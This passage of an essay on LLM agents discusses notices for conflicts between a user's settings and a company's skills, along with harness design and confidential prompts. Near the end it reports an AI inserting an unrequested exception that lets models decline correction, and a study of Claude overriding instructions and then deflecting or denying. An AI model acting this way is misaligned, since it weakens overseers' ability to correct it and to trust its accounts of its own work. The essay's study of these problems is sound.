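### A notice for one conflict

An employee might turn on a "short answers" setting, which adds a sentence to her agent's prompt. Her company may also have installed a skill for questions about failed payments that requires a full explanation of the cause, the evidence and the next steps. If she asks why a customer's payment failed and gets 400 words, the setting will seem broken to her.

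Users could not learn from a help page what to expect, because models differ. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* tested style conflicts between a user's saved preferences and a developer's skill. The skill won 87% of the decided runs on GPT-OSS, but only 39% and 32% on two Llama models. Placing the skill closer to the user's request lowered the Llama figures to 21% and 15% and made no difference on GPT-OSS.

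The agent could instead show her a notice under the answer:

> This answer is longer than your "short answers" setting allows because the company's failed-payments skill requires a full explanation. Your setting still applies to other questions. The payments team can change the skill. **Shorten this answer**

The notice covers what applied, what yielded and who can change it. The button gives her a way out that does not depend on the payments team, and she uses it only after the full explanation has reached her. The design can be tried against other outcomes of the same conflict:

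| Outcome | What the agent should show |
|---|---|
| The skill takes effect and the answer is long | The notice above |
| The setting takes effect and the answer is short | A notice that the skill calls for a full explanation, with a button to show it |
| The answer opens with a two-line summary and the full explanation follows | Nothing, if the setting allows details after a short answer |
| The answer is long, but the skill never loaded | No mention of the skill, because the agent simply failed to follow the setting |

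A notice matters more for the second outcome than for the first, because readers can see that an answer is too long but can't see what a short answer left out. If it omitted a warning that retrying the payment would charge the customer twice, the reader would have no reason to ask for it.

The fourth outcome shows why the model should not write the notice alone. The harness records which fragments it sent and can store the name of the team that maintains each one, so it can supply those facts and prevent a notice about a skill that was never in the prompt.

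It would be better if the harness also made the choice. The company could mark the skill as governing length, and the harness could then leave out the "short answers" sentence whenever it sends the skill. The notice would then describe something the software had done. Call-screening announcements on telephones were reliable for the same reason, since the system that blocked a call also played the announcement.

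This works only if the harness can detect the skill before it sends the setting. But a skill often loads mid-session, after the model has received the sentence about short answers. The harness would then have to add a message that suspends the setting, as Codex does when permissions change. The model might not follow that message, so the harness would need to check the length of the answer before showing a notice.

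Under the telephone standards, some warnings also came earlier, when a customer tried to turn on a service incompatible with one she already had. An agent's settings menu could similarly display "The failed-payments skill overrides this" beside "short answers", so that the employee would know about the exception before she ran into it.

Letting the employee set priorities, as Zave proposed for busy phone lines, can't settle this conflict because the company also has a say. The company could mark its skill as either a recommendation or a requirement, and let the employee rank only recommendations below her own setting. When a requirement overrides her setting, the most useful part of the notice is the name of the team she can ask about it.

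To test whether people understand such a notice, researchers could show half the participants an answer with the notice and the other half the same answer without it, then ask everyone which instruction took effect and how they would change it. They should also include some answers without a conflict, to see whether people start to blame the skill for every long reply.

### Too many notices

An agent that reported every conflict would be tiresome to use. Huang and colleagues' program found 190 competing preferences in five spreadsheet skills, and users would gain nothing from hearing about most of them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) includes an account by someone who had explicitly allowed an agent to edit files but still spent most of the session "clicking through its confirmations".

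That complaint concerns questions, which are more disruptive than notices because work stops until the user answers. An agent should ask when a wrong choice would be hard to undo, as when deleting files. It can show a notice when it has overridden one of the user's own instructions and she would care about the result. It can record other conflicts in a log that she opens when something looks wrong. A notice she has already seen can shrink to an icon.

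Better controls would also reduce the need for notices. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 56.1% of survey respondents wanted finer control over what agents may access or do. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid paying constant attention.

### Confidential instructions

Operators may treat a prompt as a trade secret, or worry that people who know its rules will get around them. The notice about failed payments doesn't quote the skill. If the skill's name is also sensitive, the notice can refer to "an instruction from your company" instead, and the employee will still know whom to ask.

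In a few cases, revealing that an instruction exists would do harm. For example, a bank would not want its agent to tell a customer that a fraud rule had shortened the answer. But the exception should be narrow, because users can't report mistakes in an instruction they don't know exists. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when the harness runs on the user's own computer, where Zechner recorded the full prompts.

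### Explanations that may not match the cause

Notices written by the model raise a harder problem because the model may be wrong about why it did something. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026) describes a case that Lundqvist calls highly anecdotal. He was using Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents meant to make another model accept correction "even in extreme cases". Claude added an exception he had not requested, which let a model decline to carry out a change it found abhorrent. When he pressed for a reason, Claude acknowledged adding the clause, said its notes contained no reason for it, and offered a guess that began with "Most likely".

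AlShikh's follow-up questions have the same weakness. He challenged Claude over 65 of its overrides, for up to four turns each. In 75.4% of cases it admitted to substituting its own judgment, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. A model that tends to agree with its accuser would make such an admission whether or not it was true, even though an admission is easier to believe than a denial.

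Developers can check an explanation by removing the supposed cause, as xAI and Anthropic did with suspicious lines. Suppose answers about failed payments average 400 words with both the setting and the skill. If they drop to 100 words without the skill, the notice was right about the cause. If they stay near 400, something else makes them long, perhaps the operator's prompt or the model's default behavior. If removing the setting instead makes the answers grow to 600 words, the setting was still shortening them, and the notice should describe it as relaxed rather than overridden.

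Differences this large show up in a handful of runs, whereas the small declines in success rates take hundreds to detect. A developer could run the comparison once for each pair of setting and skill known to conflict, and repeat it when the model changes. Claude Code users can make a rougher comparison with safe mode, which turns off nearly all their customizations at once.

Such a comparison shows what usually makes the answers long, but the cause may be different in any particular reply. When the model made the choice, the harness can't determine the cause, so the word "because" in the proposed notice is unsupported. A more careful notice would state only that the setting was on, that the skill was in use and requires a full explanation, and that the answer ran to 400 words.
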